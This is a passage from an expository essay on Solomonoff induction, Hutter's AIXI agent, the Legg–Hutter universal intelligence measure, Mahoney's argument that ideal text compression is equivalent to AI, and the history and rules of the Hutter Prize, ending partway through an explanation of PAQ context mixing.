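$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(0 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu)$$

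The term in brackets is the squared difference between the predictor's probability of a 0 at step t and the true probability, given the earlier symbols. The theorem averages this squared difference over the sequences that μ can produce and sums it over all steps. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) states the bound up to an additive constant.

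If μ takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 347. A gap of 0.1 contributes 0.01, so the expected number of gaps at least that large is at most about 35,000, even in an endless sequence. Hutter also bounded the loss from acting on the forecasts. With the same μ, if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would make a million errors on average, Solomonoff's predictor would make at most about 54,000 more on average. Hutter thought it fair to say that, leaving computation aside, the problem of sequence prediction was solved.

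The bound does not determine when the errors occur. If the source changes its behaviour after a million symbols, the predictor may do badly at that point. Tens of thousands of errors hardly matter over a billion symbols, but they could fill a short text. The predictor also cannot foresee the tosses of a fair coin and learns only to give heads a probability of 50%. The theorem assumes that nobody's forecasts or actions affect what comes next, which is false for an agent in the world.

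### Adding actions and rewards

According to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Solomonoff's theory did not advance for more than twenty years, until the work on AIXI began. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter combined Solomonoff's theory with sequential decision theory, which John von Neumann and Richard Bellman had founded. Sequential decision theory finds the best sequence of actions from known probabilities, and Solomonoff's predictor supplies the probabilities when they are unknown.

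The agent and its environment take turns. At each step the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a number r, the reward. AIXI chooses its action at step k by the following rule, where m is the last step of its life:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big(r_k + \cdots + r_m\big) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

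The sum on the far right is Solomonoff's prior with actions added. It covers every program q that returns the given observations and rewards when fed the agent's actions, and it gives shorter programs more weight. The bracket adds up the rewards from now to the end. The alternating maxima and sums on the left represent planning, in which the agent takes the best action at its own turns and averages over what might happen at the environment's turns. A chess program searches in much the same way, except that it assumes the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program, instead of averaging over possible replies.

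Hutter said in his Lex Fridman Podcast interview that "prediction is not all we want to do". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use a playground slide to show why planning matters. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward at every step. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down at the next step earns sixteen times the reward for resting at that step. All the rewards halve with each step. Over the first two steps, resting earns 0.031 and then 0.016, about 0.047 in total, while climbing and then sliding earns 0 and then 0.25. An agent that chose the action with the best immediate reward would stay at the bottom, even if it predicted all four rewards perfectly.

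Good performance is also harder to guarantee for an agent than for a predictor. A predictor sees the right answer after a wrong guess, but an agent may be unable to recover from a wrong action. Hutter gives the example of two environments in which the first action determines whether the agent receives reward 1 or reward 0 forever, with the effects of the actions swapped between the two. An agent that does not know which environment it is in cannot be sure of choosing well, so no bound like the one for prediction can hold for every environment. Hutter proved that AIXI's probabilities converge to the true ones for the actions it actually takes, but this does not show that its behaviour converges to the best behaviour.

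AIXI receives its reward from outside and has to search through possible futures to make use of its predictions. It is therefore evidence against the claim that a good enough text predictor would be generally intelligent, at least if intelligence includes achieving goals. It better supports the weaker view that learning about an unknown world is a matter of prediction, and that a planner can then use the predictions to choose actions.

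### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, worked with Hutter on turning AIXI into a yardstick. After comparing definitions by psychologists and others, they settled on the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter expressed this as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, E is the set of all computable environments, and V is the agent's expected total reward, at most 1, in environment μ. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

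Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low on this measure because it does superbly in one complicated environment and badly in nearly all others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has followed which observation, and with what reward, scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Letting the learner remember two steps back instead of one raises its score further, as does letting it plan two steps ahead.

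Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. They also want the measure to reward sound judgment rather than luck. In one example, a questioner has paid for every "yes" and kept the money after a "no", but will shoot anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth round. "Yes" is still the intelligent answer in that round, and an agent gets credit for it because the measure averages over all environments.

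The score depends only on an agent's actions, so two agents that always act alike get the same score, even if one could predict the next observation far better. Prediction raises the score only when the agent uses it to choose its actions.

### Mahoney's summary of the theory

The word "compressing" entered popular accounts of AIXI largely through Matt Mahoney, who wrote that Hutter had proved that the search for a rational agent's best behaviour is "equivalent to compressing its observations". Bowery (2006), in *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence*, posted the passage to an internet newsgroup in August 2006, when the Hutter Prize had just begun. Mahoney's own argument for text compression, covered in the next section, rests on the Turing test.

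Hutter's own papers support much less than Mahoney claims. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) offers "strong arguments" that the agent is optimal, and in the 2003 exposition Hutter still lists its universal optimality as something he expects. The exposition also states that active systems "cannot be reduced to induction systems", which is nearly the opposite of Mahoney's sentence. Finding the shortest program that explains the observations would give an agent a model of its world, but the agent would still have to decide what to do. AIXI also averages over all the programs that fit the observations instead of acting on the shortest one alone.

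Hutter told Fridman that he sees no difference between compression, understanding and prediction, and the Human Knowledge Compression Contest page describes good prediction as "key for being able to act well". But the same page adds that sequential decision theory turns a model into rational actions, a step Mahoney's sentence leaves out.

### A version that runs

In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues published *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, which describes a working agent, often called MC-AIXI, built on the same plan. They replaced the set of all programs in the predictor with context tree weighting, a compression method from the 1990s. A context tree is a rule for how many of the preceding bits to use in predicting the next one, and it keeps a count of the 0s and 1s that followed each pattern of those bits. If a pattern has been followed by three 1s and one 0, for example,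 the estimated probability of another 1 is (3 + ½)/(4 + 1), or 0.7.

Context tree weighting averages the predictions of all trees up to a chosen depth, giving more weight to trees with shorter descriptions, as Solomonoff's prior does with programs. There are 458,330 possible trees at a depth of five bits, and the number roughly squares with each further bit. The method computes the exact average without listing the trees, in time proportional to the depth. Veness and colleagues adapted the method to predict observations and rewards given the agent's actions.

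Searching through all futures, as Hutter's equation requires, is also far too slow, so the agent simulates a sample of them in its learned model. It simulates more futures for the actions that have looked good so far, then takes the action with the highest average reward.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small mazes, tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker, rock-paper-scissors and a version of Pac-Man in which it sees only part of the board. The same program learned each game from its observations and rewards without being given the rules. The rock-paper-scissors opponent plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with it. Against a random move, all three choices earn the same on average, but only scissors can lose to rock, which lets the agent play paper in the next round for a certain win. Playing scissors against every random move gives the agent a sure win in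 one round in four, for an average reward of 0.25 per round. A player with the same perfect predictions who looks only one round ahead, and so chooses at random whenever the opponent does, averages 0.1.

With enough experience, the agent reached or came close to the best possible score in the small games, but it fell well short in Pac-Man. There it learned to avoid walls, find food and flee from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating the pill that makes them vulnerable. Its predictor can use only patterns in a fixed number of recent bits, so it could never recognise the digits of π, for example. The experiment shows that a compressor can serve as an agent's model of a very small world.

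### Objections

Neither AIXI nor the Legg–Hutter score is computable. Hutter therefore defined AIXItl, a version of AIXI limited to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per action. He proved that, under a particular ordering of agents, it does at least as well as any other agent within those limits, but it needs on the order of t × 2ˡ steps to choose an action. A limit of 300 bits, about 37 characters of program text, makes 2ˡ about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a mailing list contributor called the work more exciting theoretically than practically because AIXItl tries every other program before settling on the best one. Another contributor replied that in practice the exponent could be small enough for human-level AI, but gave no calculation.

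Legg and Hutter defend the score as a definition that practical tests can approximate. They note that mathematicians similarly define a random sequence as one with no regularity at all, although no one can test for every regularity. For a practical test, they suggest generating environments from random programs and weighting an agent's results by the programs' lengths.

Critics have also questioned the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts defining intelligence by performance in decisions, but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weights. Hutter acknowledged in the Fridman interview that one can simply accept the principle because it has worked in science. He added that favouring simple hypotheses is provably the best strategy if simple rules govern the world, which is itself an assumption.

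The choice of reference machine is a more serious difficulty, because it determines which programs count as simple. Someone could design a machine on which a bizarre program is one bit long. The effect on prediction is limited, though. If the interpreter between two machines is 1,000 bits long, a predictor based on the odd machine loses at most about 1,000 bits more on any sequence than a predictor based on the other. This bound gives no protection on a sequence of a hundred symbols, but the extra loss is negligible over a billion.

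The choice of universal machine can matter more for agents than for predictors. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the machine could alter the ranking of agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones. In 2015 Jan Leike, then Hutter's doctoral student, and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how large the effect could be. They constructed a machine that gives great weight to a world where any departure from some fixed behaviour, however foolish, brings zero reward forever. As long as that behaviour earns a little reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never finds out that the hypothesis is false. A predictor would recover, because it would keep receiving data that contradicted the hypothesis.

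Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the same paper, Leike and Hutter showed that this does not distinguish AIXI from other agents. Every agent is Pareto optimal in the set of all computable environments, because for any way of behaving, some environment rewards exactly that. They concluded that the Legg–Hutter score is subjective. One reply is to allow only simple reference machines, but there is no agreed way to choose one.

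In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg himself argued against the hope that Solomonoff's theory might lead to a short, elegant and computable general predictor. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs it and always prints the opposite of its forecast. The predictor is wrong about this sequence at every step, and the program is only a few lines longer than the predictor. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more. Legg also proved, with an argument related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that beyond a moderate level of complexity mathematicians cannot prove that a given predictor can learn every sequence up to that level.

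Legg's result rules out a short formula that predicts everything, but a very large program could still be a powerful predictor. His requirement is also severe, because it includes sequences built to defeat the predictor in question, and ordinary English is not built that way. Large neural networks fit this description of a powerful predictor fairly well. They contain billions of numbers that are set by training rather than written by hand, and researchers can prove very little about what they will do.

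### Neural networks as approximate universal predictors

Solomonoff's prior is the distribution of outputs from random programs, so one can draw samples from it, at least for programs that finish quickly. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained neural networks, including transformers, on such samples. They wrote random programs for a very simple universal machine, ran them for a limited time, and trained the networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. A network that minimises its log loss on samples from a distribution learns that distribution's probabilities, so with unlimited size and training, and no limit on the programs' running time, the network would become Solomonoff's predictor. Their networks were small and the sequences short, but the networks learned general prediction strategies, and larger ones predicted better.

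Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who include Hutter and Legg, extend this argument to large language models in *From AGI to ASI*. They suggest that training a very large model to predict the text of the internet can count as an approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. To get a general agent, they would add explicit planning to the predictor, as AIXI does. They say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive, and they grant that Hutter's theory has not been the main force behind modern AI.

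In principle, most of AIXI's planning can move into the predictor. Hutter mentioned the idea to Fridman as an interesting variation, in which the agent tries to predict its own future actions as well as its observations. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues developed it in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. Their agent predicts its own later actions, uses that forecast to estimate the reward that would follow each possible action now, and takes the action with the highest estimate. They proved that its behaviour converges to AIXI's under certain conditions. The agent does much less explicit planning than AIXI, but it still relies on a reward and has to choose the best action at each step.

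*From AGI to ASI* uses the Legg–Hutter score mainly to put machines on a single scale. It defines AGI as a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would outperform large groups of experts in virtually every field, for instance tens of thousands of people working on one problem for ten years. AIXI is the scale's upper limit, which real systems can approach but not reach. Genewein and colleagues stress that they do not use the score literally, and nobody has computed it for a current model. They also note that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's training method. A model already trained on internet text should be compared with an AIXI that has been given the same text.

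They acknowledge that the choice of reference machine can matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources, so that the predictor's measure of simplicity comes from the world. They also describe a fault in AIXI that better approximations would not fix. AIXI assumes that a program can compute its environment, but no program can compute AIXI, so its hypotheses exclude any world that contains AIXI itself or another agent like it. In 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues proposed an extension that allows for such worlds.

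## Matt Mahoney's argument that compressing text is equivalent to AI

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology, argued from the Turing test that a good enough text compressor would be intelligent. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999) proposed replacing the judge with a compression test. A researcher would use the machine's language model with an arithmetic coder to compress a body of English text. Mahoney would count the machine as intelligent if it needed 1.3 bits per character or less, the upper limit for people found with Shannon's guessing game and Cover and King's betting game.

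Mahoney wanted a cheap, repeatable test, and he thought the Loebner competition, an annual Turing test with prizes, was neither. In 1998, judges ranked its winning program above a human contestant in 15% of comparisons. Some human contestants tried to mislead the judges, and one always answered the judge's second-to-last message instead of the last. A judge could have identified most of the programs by their lack of typing errors.

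### From predicting text to passing the Turing test

Mahoney gave the argument its shortest form on the rationale page for his text compression benchmark, which he wrote in 2006 and revised until 2009. Let P(s) be the probability that a string s occurs in human speech or writing, where s can be a whole conversation. Mahoney assumes that the judge and the human contestant share the same P, and that both use it to choose their own words and to decide how natural someone else's words are. A machine that can compute P for every string can also compute how likely a person is to give answer a to question q:

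$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{P(qa)}{P(q)}$$

Here qa is the question followed by the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conversation ending in "What is the largest state?" has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and that the same conversation followed by "Alaska" has a probability of 7 × 10⁻³¹. Dividing the second number by the first gives "Alaska" a probability of 0.7 as the answer. If "Texas" gets 0.2 and "California" 0.1, the machine gives each answer with that probability. It makes the same mistakes as a person, and as often, so the judge can only guess which one is the machine.

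Mahoney argued that a machine that knew the probability distribution P of human dialogue could pass the Turing test by using P to choose its replies. An arithmetic coder produces the shortest output on average when it uses the same P, so he concluded that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test.

The judge and the human contestant need not agree perfectly. In the 1999 paper Mahoney gave each participant a separate distribution: J for the judge, C for the human contestant and M for the machine. A judge who knows nothing about how machines talk can only ask how probable each set of answers looks under J. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the machine's answers m are the human ones, and not the person's answers c, are J(m)/J(c). The average logarithm of these odds is

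$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{J(m)}{J(c)}\right] = H_J(C) - H_J(M)$$

where H_J is the cross-entropy, the average number of bits by which a contestant's answers surprise the judge. The machine passes if its answers surprise the judge no more than the person's do.

A machine can be judged human even if its distribution is wrong. If the judge and the person both give Alaska a probability of 0.7 and the other two states 0.2 and 0.1, the person's answers surprise the judge by 1.16 bits on average. A machine that always says "Alaska" surprises the judge by only 0.51 bits. After ten questions, the judge's odds are typically about 86 to 1 that the machine is the human. Mahoney therefore considered compression the more stringent test, since the best compression requires the exact distribution.

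The odds favour the machine this strongly because Mahoney's judge has no expectations about machines. Mahoney thought a fair test required this, since the judge should have had no prior contact with the contestants. A real judge who knew that computers rarely make mistakes would grow suspicious of a contestant who never made one.

### Whether people share one distribution

To support his assumption that people share the same P, Mahoney cited psychological experiments from the 1950s and 1960s. Listeners in a noisy room make fewer errors on meaningful sentences than on nonsense syllables. People also remember a string of words better the more it resembles English, and do worse on strings that follow grammar but lack real words, such as "A haky deebs reciled the dison tofently um flutest pav." These results suggest that a person uses the same knowledge of a language for hearing, remembering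 and speaking, but they are much weaker evidence that two people have the same knowledge.

Mahoney replied that differences between people help the machine. The judge expects people to vary and will attribute small oddities to personality, and an unlikely answer does no harm if the judge doesn't notice it. This is convincing for a machine that models one person. But a model of text by millions of authors blends them, so if a judge asked where it grew up, it would name each town about as often as people do. An exact model would then stay consistent, because people rarely contradict themselves about such things, though an approximate model might not.

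The argument is also about conversation, but Mahoney proposed compressing books and later Wikipedia. He acknowledged in 1999 that the text on the internet was not exactly in the form of questions and answers. He replied that a program able to complete "The largest state in the U.S. is ___" has solved the same kind of problem as one that answers the question. That is reasonable for facts, but a program can learn little about small talk from an encyclopedia.

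### Average loss and hard questions

A compression score is an average over ordinary text, so it gives little weight to some abilities that a judge could choose to test. Bowery (2006) announced the new contest to an internet newsgroup in *Introducing the Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge*, and in the discussion that followed Mahoney wrote that a good compressor must be able to solve problems like "3+8=_". However, this ability improves compression very little. Suppose a passage of 1,000 characters compresses to 1,000 bits and contains one such sum. A program that knows no arithmetic might give "11" a probability of 1/20 and need 4.3 bits to encode it, while a program that can add needs almost none. The difference is 0.4% of the total. A program could therefore come within half a percent of the best possible score and still fail ten sums in a row from a judge.

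The argument is exact only for a perfect model. Suppose human conversation has an entropy of 1 bit per character and a model needs 1.01. Over 5,000 characters the excess is 50 bits, so a judge who knew both distributions could typically recognise the human at odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1. Real judges are far less discerning, so a much worse model might fool them, but Mahoney's proof does not establish how much worse it could be.

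Mahoney's threshold of 1.3 bits per character did not last. In July 2007 Baldrson, a contributor to the technology site Slashdot, announced in *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold* that a compressor had reached 1.319 bits per character on Wikipedia text and was within 1% of the threshold for artificial intelligence. Compressors have since beaten Shannon's upper estimate "by far", according to the Hutter Prize organisers, but those programs still cannot hold a conversation. The comparison with Shannon's estimate was always loose, because about a quarter of the larger Wikipedia file is tables, links and formatting codes, which Shannon's passages did not contain. By 2009 Mahoney was asking for a program that predicted the benchmark text as well as a person could, though he acknowledged that nobody had measured how well a person could predict it.

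The best compressor Mahoney tried in 1999 needed between 1.68 and 1.96 bits per character on three books, which he had reduced to letters and spaces. He took the gap between these results and the 1.3 from Shannon's experiments with people as a sign that compression, like AI, was still unsolved. But the program had to learn English from each book, the shortest of which had only 135,059 characters, whereas Shannon's subjects had known English since childhood.

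Another of Mahoney's experiments gives some support to the claim that better compression shows greater understanding. He swapped pairs of letters within words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases in a Thomas Hardy novel. The swaps are reversible, so the scrambled book contains the same information as the original. Scrambling generally worsened compression more for the better compressors, and Mahoney took this as evidence that they made greater use of grammar and meaning. However, swapping phrases also creates unusual letter sequences at the joins, which take more bits to encode, even for a program that uses only the last few letters. Mahoney later wrote that none of the common compressors modelled text above the level of words.

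### Lookup tables and tests based on complexity

The philosopher Ned Block raised a different objection to the Turing test in 1981. He argued that a machine could pass by looking up each reply in a table of every sensible conversation, and that such a machine would not be intelligent. The table would be too large to build. If text carries 1 bit of information per character, there are about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ likely conversations of 5,000 characters, a number with about 1,500 digits. But Block's objection was about what intelligence means, so it is enough that the table is logically possible.

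Two years before Mahoney's paper, Dowe and Hajek (*A computational extension to the Turing Test*, 1997) proposed requiring the machine to hold a compressed representation of the subject it talks about, as well as to converse well, which rules out a lookup table. Mahoney made compression the whole test. His 2006 benchmark also guards against lookup tables, by adding the size of the decompression program to that of the compressed file. According to *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, this rule now excludes the very large models with which AI has improved.

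José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, applied Kolmogorov complexity to puzzles instead of English text. In a test he and a colleague published in 1998, a person or program continues a series of letters, such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). The length of the rule behind the series determines its difficulty, so the tester does not need to measure how many people get it wrong. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) extended the approach to an "anytime" test, which the examiner can stop at any point and still get an estimate. In *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (2012), Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues aimed to make such a test work for people, animals and machines. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) uses related ideas to test current AI models.

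These tests require almost no knowledge of the world, while Mahoney's requires a great deal. He told the newsgroup that a compression contest tests how much a program knows, or how fast it can learn. A program could therefore score well by knowing many facts, with little skill in reasoning. Puzzle tests have a weakness too. *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests* notes that programs can do well on ordinary IQ tests, because those tests measure narrow abilities that go together with broader ones in people but may not in machines. Text prediction could have the same weakness.

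### Compression and explanation

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo continued to connect intelligence with compression, but in a 2011 paper with Das they warned against a "naive view" of intelligence as compression and distinguished between two ways of encoding data. A two-part code first encodes a single hypothesis, then uses it to encode the data. A one-part code mixes the predictions of all the hypotheses, as Solomonoff's predictor does, without selecting one.

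The mixture compresses slightly better. In the earlier example of the string 010101, naming the shortest program takes 10 bits, while Solomonoff's weighted sum over the four programs gives the string a code of 9.79 bits, so the mixture would win on Mahoney's test. Dowe and colleagues nevertheless preferred the two-part code for agents with limited resources, and especially for agents that cooperate with others. A doctor who weighs twenty possible illnesses may predict a patient's next symptom best by averaging over all of them, but has to name one or two to tell a colleague what is wrong. *Compression/prediction inference in intelligence, Matching pennies, elusive model paradox* (Dowe, 2011) described this as a choice between inference and prediction as measures of intelligence. Dowe had been close to both Solomonoff and Chris Wallace, who had developed the two-part method. If intelligence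 includes giving explanations that other people can use, a system with a better compression score is not always more intelligent.

### Lossless compression and human memory

Most of the objections in 2006 concerned the requirement that the decompressor restore every character. Ben Rudiak-Gould wrote in the newsgroup that the meaningless details of how Wikipedia presents its information would probably fill most of the compressed file. He compared this with physics, where a compressed record of all past experiments might contain a few kilobytes of theory and terabytes of random measurement error, and intelligence would hardly shorten the record. Ian Parker, another contributor, argued that a person who reads an article and retells it in other words has compressed it with loss, and that human intelligence works this way.

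Mahoney replied that Wikipedia contains little noise and that the noise adds the same amount to every contestant's compressed size. He also estimated that exact wording accounts for about a tenth of the compressed size of a sentence. If there are 1,000 equally good ways to express an idea, recording which one the author chose takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while a sentence of 100 characters takes about 100 bits in total. The Hutter Prize organisers add that any lossy compressor becomes lossless if one attaches a list of corrections, and that apparent noise can be informative. For instance, typing "y" for "z" suggests a particular keyboard, and so perhaps the author's country.

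The dispute continued in April 2007 on the AGI mailing list, where the AI researcher Ben Goertzel also took part (Ben G, 2007). Mark Waser objected that the 10 bits counted only the data in the compressed file. The program would also have to know which wordings are likely for every possible sentence, which he thought required far more knowledge than Mahoney allowed. Mahoney answered that statistical language models were already lossless and learned efficiently. He challenged Waser to find a 100-character sentence that could be written in 2⁵⁰ ways without changing its meaning, since only then would wording make up half of the information, but he had no measurement of the true share.

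Mahoney was right that noise does not make the contest unfair, but Rudiak-Gould's objection is a good one against using the score to measure understanding. Saving a kilobyte on timestamps or the order of articles improves a contestant's score as much as saving a kilobyte by modelling the meaning of sentences.

A related objection was that people are intelligent but cannot compress text. David Clark wrote on the mailing list that a test no human can pass is a poor test. Mahoney replied that the brain's noisy neurons never compute quite the same probabilities twice, so a person could not decode the file exactly. People do the hard part, recognising that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod", and a computer can easily turn probabilities into codes. This reply succeeds because the test measures prediction, which people can do.

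### Whether text alone can teach about the world

Mahoney conceded that it was an open question whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone, but he thought that words could teach any knowledge that a conversation can test. Although people learn that the sky is blue by looking at it, a blind person can answer a question about its colour after being told the answer. Mahoney observed that Google found more pages with "the sky is blue" than with "the sky is green".

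The newsgroup argued about this using the word "lock" as an example. Parker reported that Google's translation program had used the Spanish word for a door lock when translating text about a boat going through a lock. Mahoney replied that a good compressor would have to distinguish the two senses, because it must give "the boat went through the lock" a higher probability than "the boat went through the padlock". It could learn the difference from text, since one sense of "lock" occurs near "key" and "door" and the other near "ship" and "canal". Another contributor, Niels, doubted that a program could understand what people mean by a lock without ever having seen or opened one. Mahoney asked how anyone could test whether a machine understands or only gives the right answers.

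The Hutter Prize organisers make the same case more tentatively. They call it plausible that a program could work out spatial relations from enough descriptions such as "the white house right of the beautiful tree", and they cite the writer Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf. Keller is a weak example, because she still had touch, taste and smell. She learned the word "water" when her teacher spelled it into one of her hands while water ran over the other.

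Mahoney's argument requires only that text contain enough information to answer a judge's typed questions, including questions about locks and colours, which is less than Niels and others demanded of it. It does not settle whether the machine would mean the same thing by "blue" as a person does, or whether it could open a lock.

### Better compressors as a route to AI

Many of Mahoney's critics accepted that a perfect compressor would be intelligent but doubted that improving compressors was the way to build one. Goertzel, writing as Ben G, agreed that "awesome compression abilities" could serve as a test for advanced AGI. But he compared gradually improving existing compressors to trying to reach the moon by improving pogo sticks, and thought a different sort of design was needed.

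David Kinny made a similar criticism of the appeal to AIXI in the thread that Bowery opened with Mahoney's summary of Hutter's work. He asked how a brute-force method that learns absurdly slowly could show anyone how to build intelligence with realistic resources. Mahoney answered that the prize served the "lesser goal" of language modelling, and that AIXI only helped to justify an admittedly controversial approach.

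Mahoney had doubts about the route as well. *Google Founder* (Bowery, 2007) circulated a talk in which Larry Page predicted that AI would come from a lot of computation and little clever theory, and Mahoney tended to agree. He had chosen a gigabyte of text for his benchmark because he estimated that a person reads and hears about that much in a lifetime, and he hoped the limit would force programmers to work out how people learn language. Google could avoid that problem by counting word sequences in far more text. Mahoney wrote that a program rarely finds an exact match for more than about three words in a row in a gigabyte, but can match about five in 10 terabytes. He said this "is not AI, but it gets you closer."

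Mahoney also argued on the rationale page that a much larger test file would lead to worse models, since programs could count phrases instead of learning grammar and meaning. That was a fair description of n-gram models. Neural networks later benefited greatly from more text, and companies now train them on thousands of times his estimate of a lifetime's language.

### How well the argument describes chatbots

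In 2023 Mahoney told the AGI mailing list that he had started his benchmark with the claim that text prediction is all a machine needs to pass the Turing test. He said the results were "now paying off", because the top compressors used neural networks, as the recently released large language models did. The leading compressor did resemble those models, since it used a transformer, but Google researchers had published that design in 2017 for translation. The resemblance is therefore not evidence that the benchmark led to the models.

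Mahoney's formula describes fairly well how a chatbot produces an answer. The program extends the conversation one token at a time, using the probability of each token given everything before it. Developers often make it favour the more likely tokens, which is close to the strategy that Mahoney found would beat his judge in 1999.

His account leaves out the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. A pure predictor may continue a question with more questions, as an exam paper does. Companies therefore train the model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, so its replies no longer follow the distribution of what people would say. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges talked for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. They took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular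 kind of person, and 36% of the time without that instruction.

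## The Hutter Prize and the programs that won it

The Hutter Prize pays programmers who compress a fixed extract of the English Wikipedia further than anyone has before. It began in 2006 as a contest based on Mahoney's argument, and Marcus Hutter, who defined AIXI, funds it. The organisers expected that better compressors would have to be smarter, and twenty years of records now give some evidence on whether they were right.

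### From the C-Prize to the Hutter Prize

The idea for the prize came from Jim Bowery, who had long promoted technology prizes. In *The C-Prize*, Bowery (2005) proposed paying for the shortest program that prints a large body of text without any input. He argued that engineers mostly work by improving some measurable quantity and that AI research had none. He thought the compression ratio could be that quantity, and he named Mahoney's 1999 paper as one of his inspirations.

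Mahoney replied in the same thread that he had asked the US National Science Foundation the year before to fund an almost identical prize of $50,000, and that it had declined. Bowery wanted the prize to use the terabyte of text with which Peter Turney had just matched human scores on verbal analogies from the SAT, the American college admission test. Mahoney objected that few people had a computer that could process so much, and suggested about a gigabyte. He calculated that someone who hears 150 words a minute for twelve hours a day takes in about 4 GB of text in twenty years, which zips to about 1 GB.

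Bowery then suggested Wikipedia, preferably in many languages, since a compressor might learn to translate between them. He also worried that people who knew about the contest might plant passages in Wikipedia that only they knew how to compress, and he downloaded a copy that weekend. The organisers eventually chose the English edition as it stood on 3 March 2006.

Hutter put up €50,000, and the contest opened in August 2006 with enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of that file. Entries arrived within days. The first two failed, one because it used too much memory and the other because it improved on Mahoney's own compressor by only 0.9%, short of the required 1%. Alexander Rhatushnyak then submitted six versions of his program in five weeks, each smaller than the last, and won €3,416. According to the organisers, he had no computer powerful enough to test his code and cycled eight kilometres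 to a friend's house to use one.

### The rules

In 2020 Hutter increased the size of the text, the nominal fund and the limits on time, memory and disk space tenfold. The text became enwik9, the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump, and the fund became €500,000. Under the current rules, a contestant submits a compressor that reads enwik9 and writes a self-extracting archive, a program that reproduces enwik9 exactly when it runs with no input and no network connection. The score S is the combined size of the compressor and the archive.

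Neither program may use more than 10 GB of memory, more than 100 GB of disk or any graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip companies use to train neural networks. Each may run for 70,000/T hours, where T is the machine's score on a standard speed test. This allows 49 hours on one core of the organisers' test laptop. Using all four cores raises T and cuts the limit to 15 hours, so contestants gain little by it. Contestants may tune their programs to enwik9 as closely as they like, and the programs need not work on any other file.

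A new record earns

$$\text{Award} = Z \times \frac{L - S}{L}$$

where L is the previous record and Z is €500,000. In September 2024, for example, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reduced the record from 112,578,322 bytes to 110,793,128. They saved 1.59%, and Hutter paid them €7,950. The fund does not shrink after an award, and the smallest possible award is €5,000.

Nobody beat the starting record for the larger contest in 2020, so from January 2021 Hutter relaxed the target by 5,000 bytes a day until someone won. Artemiy Margaritov won in May, and his entry would have passed the 1% mark even without the relaxed target.

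### How context mixing works

Every winning program descends from PAQ, a family of compressors that Mahoney began in 2002. PAQ uses context mixing, in which many small predictors each estimate the next bit and the program learns how much weight to give each estimate. In *Data Compression Explained*, Mahoney (2010) calls the rule that combines these estimates logistic mixing.

A computer stores each ordinary letter as eight bits, and PAQ predicts one bit at a time. Each predictor therefore has to supply only one number, the probability that the next bit is a 1. The probability of a whole letter is the product of the probabilities predicted for its eight bits. Each predictor looks at a different part of the preceding text, called its context, and keeps a record of which bits have followed that context before. One might use the last two letters, another the word so far. A third looks for the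 most recent place where the same long string occurred and predicts that the text will continue in the same way.

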